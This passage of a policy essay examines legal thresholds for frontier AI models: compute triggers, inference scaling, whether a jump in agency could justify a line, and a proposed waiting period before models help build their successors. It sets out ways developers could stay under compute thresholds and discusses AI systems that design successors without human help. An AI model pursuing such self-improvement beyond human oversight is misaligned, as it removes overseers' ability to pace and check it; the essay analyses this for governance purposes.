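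Agency is closer to the purpose of the rule than training computation is, but regulators learn about it later and find it harder to measure. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training computation should never be the only trigger and works best as an easy first filter to select models for closer examination. They also want regulators to be able to change the threshold and replace the metric.

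### Computation at the time of use

Even as a first filter, a training threshold assumes that training largely determines what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why this assumption is failing. Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it, and a reasoning model can improve its answers by using more of it. Ord gives a rule of thumb, in which each quantity counts factors of ten:

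effective scale = training computation + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is below both legal lines. With 10,000 times the usual inference, its effective scale is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, which is above both. By the same rule, it would reach the European line with about 27 times the usual inference and the Californian line with about 720 times. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in inference usually replaces about a hundredfold increase in training.

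The rule of thumb has limits. Many methods for using extra inference stop helping after a while, and researchers need time to find better ones. Extra inference also helps some tasks much more than others, with the largest gains when a program can check the answer or when the task would take a person a long time. Much of what people want from agents fits both descriptions, so training thresholds are likely to be least reliable for agents.

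If inference counted toward the legal total, the same model could be above the line for a customer who pays for long reasoning and below it for everyone else. That would fit poorly with present rules, which, Ord points out, aim to regulate dangerous objects, not their dangerous uses. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference, but thinks this would make the rules more complex and the lines less clear. Lawmakers have not tried it, and in September 2026 *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the AI Act attached no obligation to inference.

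A natural threshold in scale would have the same problem. If a model becomes highly agentic only when it gets a hundred times the usual inference compute, its size does not determine which side of the jump it is on. Regulators could judge every model by its performance with the most inference compute that anyone could plausibly afford. But as prices fell, some models would cross the line long after release without having been changed.

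### The evidence against each premise

A jump in agency would mark a natural threshold only if few models had intermediate levels of agency, and if planning, tool use and persistence rose together at the same point in all models. Risk would also have to rise at that point, and regulators would have to notice the jump in time to act.

On present evidence, there is no empty range between models with low agency and models with high agency. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially for years, with successive models spread along the trend. Planning features strengthened gradually with model size in the Qwen-3 family, and the coherence of models' preferences rose steadily. Some jumps do occur, such as the formation of induction heads, but every large model goes through that one early in training. Small networks trained with different seeds did fall into two clusters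 with little between them, but nobody has trained capable agents with enough different seeds to look for such clusters.

Among finished models, the arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a jump. They started above the earlier trend on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, although smoothly accelerating curves fit the data about as well. Training for reasoning also comes closest to improving the components of agency together. It probably explains much of the rise in scores on written planning, and it made models less likely to repeat earlier mistakes. Versions that wrote out their reasoning also usually resisted goal drift better.

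In other respects, the components still don't always increase together. Goal-directedness was only weakly related to skill, and larger models sometimes didn't use helpful tools that smaller ones found. Reinforcement learning raised tool use in some experiments and nearly eliminated it in others. A model can therefore plan well without using tools readily or pursuing a goal persistently, so regulators would still have to decide how much weight to give each component.

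The requirement that the jump come at the same point in different models is the one most clearly not met. A small fine-tuned model called tools more accurately than a model many times its size that had not been fine-tuned, and models of the same size, trained on the same data, differed in what they had learned. Regulators might avoid this problem by asking whether a model has had any reasoning training, which seems to be a yes-or-no question, but that rule would cover many weak systems along with the dangerous ones, because developers can give a small model such training by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's outputs.

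The link between a jump and risk is more convincing for particular hazards. For example, OpenAI's newer models began to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. But each target has its own threshold, so the evidence does not identify a single level of agency at which danger begins.

Regulators would also struggle to detect the jump early enough to act. Testers can miss an ability that a hint in the prompt would have revealed, and forecasts based on fine-tuning weaker models reach only about six months to a year ahead.

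The argument depends on all of these premises, and the evidence contradicts at least one of them. That evidence could change, because the gaps between models may widen if AI speeds up AI research. So it is still worth asking how much a real jump would help regulators.

### What a real jump would be worth

A wide gap would make classification more reliable. Suppose a test of agency has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the legal line is at 50. If models' true abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the test puts about 8% of them on the wrong side. If half the models have a true ability of 20 and the other half 80, it misplaces only about one in 700. Developers would have fewer grounds for appeal, and regulators would less often miss a model that belongs above the line.

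A gap in scores would also make developers lose more by evading the rule. Without one, a developer whose model scores 52 can weaken it slightly, sell it with a score of 49, and lose little. If the products that customers want all sit above the gap, at around 80, the developer has to give up much more to escape the rule.

Governments that distrust one another may also find it easier to agree on a line that everyone can see. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Enemies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. An obvious jump in AI agency might give countries, or American states, a similar line to agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing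 the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Under such a law, states could easily set different lines.

Biology offers another reason not to give up on principled divisions. Biologists who accept that evolution proceeds by small steps still recognise major transitions. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, made the term standard and included the origins of chromosomes, complex cells, multicellular organisms and human language. After many of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside cells.

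These transitions are important even though intermediate forms exist. Among the volvocine algae, *Chlamydomonas* lives as a single cell, *Gonium* forms small colonies of similar cells, and a *Volvox* colony can have thousands of cells, most of which never reproduce. Biologists still regard the change from single cells to multicellular bodies as major because it created a new kind of individual on which natural selection could act. A transition is major because of the change in organisation, which can take millions of years.

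Regulators could look for a similar change in AI. A system that designs and trains its successor without human help would relate to its developers differently from one that only speeds up their work, even if systems existed at every stage in between. The analogy supports treating that difference as important, but it does not show exactly where to draw the line. Biologists identify transitions long afterwards and do not have to name the generation in which multicellular life began, whereas a regulator has to decide about a particular model within weeks or months.

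### Gaps that developers can fill or move

A gap in agency between finished models can disappear as soon as someone has a reason to build a model that falls within it. A developer can stop training early, train a smaller model, or fine-tune an older one until it reaches an intermediate level. A user can do something similar by choosing a lower effort setting.

A defender of natural thresholds could answer that laws apply to products, and that companies rarely sell half-trained models. Regulators could also judge each model at its highest effort setting, which would remove the intermediate scores that come from settings alone. But a legal line gives companies a reason to sell intermediate models. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a training-compute threshold encourages developers to stay under it without making their models less dangerous. Companies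 also use unreleased models in their own research, so copies saved partway through training could matter even if they were never released.

Developers can move a jump to a lower level of training computation, as well as fill the gap around it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to gain capability while keeping training computation below a legal threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more inference. They recommend that regulators assume reusing another model reduces the training computation needed by up to about tenfold. On that assumption, a reused model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train might count as one that took 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. They also propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. These corrections would help, but regulators would have to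 keep updating them as methods improved.

A line in measured capability is harder to move, because the same test would apply whether a model reached a given level through scale, distillation or reasoning training. However, this defense leaves out much of the original idea, which was that a jump would justify the line. The test works just as well when models occupy every level, so the line is justified by what the score means rather than by a gap between scores.

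### Danger below the jump, and jumps seen too late

A jump may also come above the level at which an agent becomes dangerous. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts at a harmful task would be well below any jump in the success rate, but its user can run it many times. If the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The real chance is somewhat lower, because an AI system's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, and a defender may notice the early failures. But an attacker can also try many targets, which makes occasional success more useful.

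Regulators could respond by placing the line below the jump. Raman and colleagues recommend this sort of safety margin because estimates of risk are uncertain, and they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds over waiting for precise ones. But the line would then fall somewhere on the lower part of the curve instead of in the gap, and regulators would have to choose the size of the margin using evidence about harm. The jump would only set an upper limit on where the line can sensibly go.

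To set a margin, regulators also need to know roughly where the jump will be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, knowing that there is an edge but not where it is. A jump in agency might be as natural a boundary as the canyon's edge, but regulators could not use it to set a margin if they located it only after a model had crossed it.

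A sharper jump separates the models on either side more clearly, but it is harder to predict from the models below it. If performance rises gradually, regulators can get some warning from weaker models. Sharp jumps can also have warning signs inside the model, as grokking does, but regulators could rely on them only if researchers found such signs for agency before the jump happened.

### Whether a good reason is enough

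These objections assume that regulators would like a natural threshold, but they may not need one. A line can be arbitrary because no reason favours it over nearby points, or because no reason supports it at all. The continuity argument shows at most that a line across agency is arbitrary in the first, milder sense. Speed limits and voting ages are arbitrary in the same sense, and few people think that is a reason to abolish them.

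A simple calculation shows how a regulator could choose a line for a reason even if capability and risk rise smoothly. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm that regulation prevents if it is, and B the burden that regulation imposes if it is not. Regulation is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when

p > B / (B + H)

The line belongs where p reaches 1% if the harm is 99 times the burden, and where p reaches 0.1% if the harm is 999 times the burden.

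To turn this into a compute threshold, suppose p follows a logistic curve with steepness k per tenfold increase in training computation. The midpoint is the amount of computation at which half of all models are dangerous. The table shows how far below the midpoint each line would be.

| Steepness (k) | Harm is 99 times the burden | Harm is 999 times the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (gradual rise) | 200 times less computation | 2,800 times less |
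| 20 (very steep rise) | 1.7 times less | 2.2 times less |

In both rows, the regulator has a reason for putting the line where it is. The line doesn't belong at the midpoint of either curve, where the rise is steepest. A steep rise helps because it makes the line's position depend less on people's values. Two officials who disagree tenfold about the ratio of harm to burden would draw their lines 14-fold apart on the gradual curve, but only 1.3-fold apart on the steep one.

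Supporters of natural thresholds are right that nobody knows p, H or B well enough to do this calculation for a real model. In practice, evidence would narrow the choice only to a wide range, and lobbying or convenience might determine where in that range regulators drew the line. A jump in risk would narrow the range, but a jump in agency would do so only if risk jumped with it, and the original argument is weak on this point.

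Any exact line also treats nearly identical models differently. Legislators can reduce this unfairness by adding duties in stages. A developer might have to report a model above a low line, submit it to outside tests above a higher one, and obtain permission to release it above the highest. Each line then makes a smaller difference to the models near it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend duties in proportion to risk.

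### Rules triggered by the size of a step

All the lines considered so far compare a model with a fixed point. A regulator could instead compare it with earlier models and act when the difference is large. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a rule among five principles for American legislation. The others cover risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and thresholds beyond which a model's safety has to keep up with its capabilities. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development. Amodei's aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months earlier, was to slow capability gains enough for risk prevention to keep up.

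The step-based rule concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. In the proposal, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement. He asks for "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes". The same problem arises for agency in the continuity argument, and Amodei does not solve it by finding a gap in the spectrum.

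Amodei instead suggests requiring a company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

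A rule like this has several advantages over a fixed line. It does not become outdated when every new model passes the old figure, as may happen to the European threshold. It also directs attention to the models people understand least, because experience with earlier models is a poorer guide after a large step. And regulators can give a reason for the length of the wait, such as the time evaluators need to test a new model.

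The wait also matters more when a jump is larger. Suppose that time horizons double every 110 days and improved models arrive continuously. A company that always waits 60 days then works with models whose horizons are about two-thirds as long as those of its newest ones. With a 14-day wait, they are 92% as long. If a new model instead had ten times the horizon of the previous one, the company would have to keep using a model with one-tenth of the new horizon until the wait ended.

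This helps explain why critics expect the proposal to achieve little if progress is smooth. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because slower research on one generation also holds back the next.

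Lifland's estimates are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Häggström considers 14 days plainly inadequate and thinks AI development should stop. They object mostly to how little time the rule would gain, which depends more on the length of the wait than on the choice of trigger.

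The trigger's phrase "significantly greater" needs a number, so regulators would still have to draw a line across a continuous quantity, in this case the size of the increase. If the number were a doubling of the time horizon, a company could go from 10 hours to 40 in three steps of about 59% each and never have to wait. The rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The second step would then trigger a wait, because its horizon of about 25 hours is more than twice the original 10.

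Regulators would also have to measure the step accurately, and a difference between two models combines the errors in both measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's full set of tasks, but not when the publicly available tasks were excluded. Under a rule triggered by a doubling, whether Anthropic had to wait would have depended on the choice of tasks.

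Perplexity might be a more stable measure of capability. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new way of using it for this purpose. Perplexity is normally the exponential of a model's loss, so it should improve smoothly and be less sensitive to a few unusual tasks. But losses are hard to compare between models that are built differently, and models with similar losses can still differ in a particular ability.

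Regulators also have to choose which earlier model to compare against. If it is the company's own previous model, a small firm catching up could face a wait even though stronger systems are already in wide use. If it is the best model in the industry, a company could take a very large step without a wait as long as it stayed just behind the leader. Anthropic's voluntary version applies to models that advance the frontier, and Parekh describes the proposed legislation as limited to companies at or near it. These limits spare small firms, but they would require companies to know how their unreleased models compare with their competitors'.

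A step-based rule cannot fully replace fixed lines. If a regulator compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, a long series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without triggering the rule. Even with a cumulative comparison, each wait ends after a set time, including for a model too dangerous to use at all. Amodei's fifth principle addresses this gap by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland doubts that such thresholds are the right tool for now and prefers to cap the computation that companies use for AI research, though that cap would also have to be set somewhere on a smooth scale.

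Twelve days before Amodei's second essay, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing AI would mean or how to do it. The waiting period partly answers this by specifying what a company may not do and for how long. Someone still has to decide how large a step counts as significant, on which tasks, and compared with which model.
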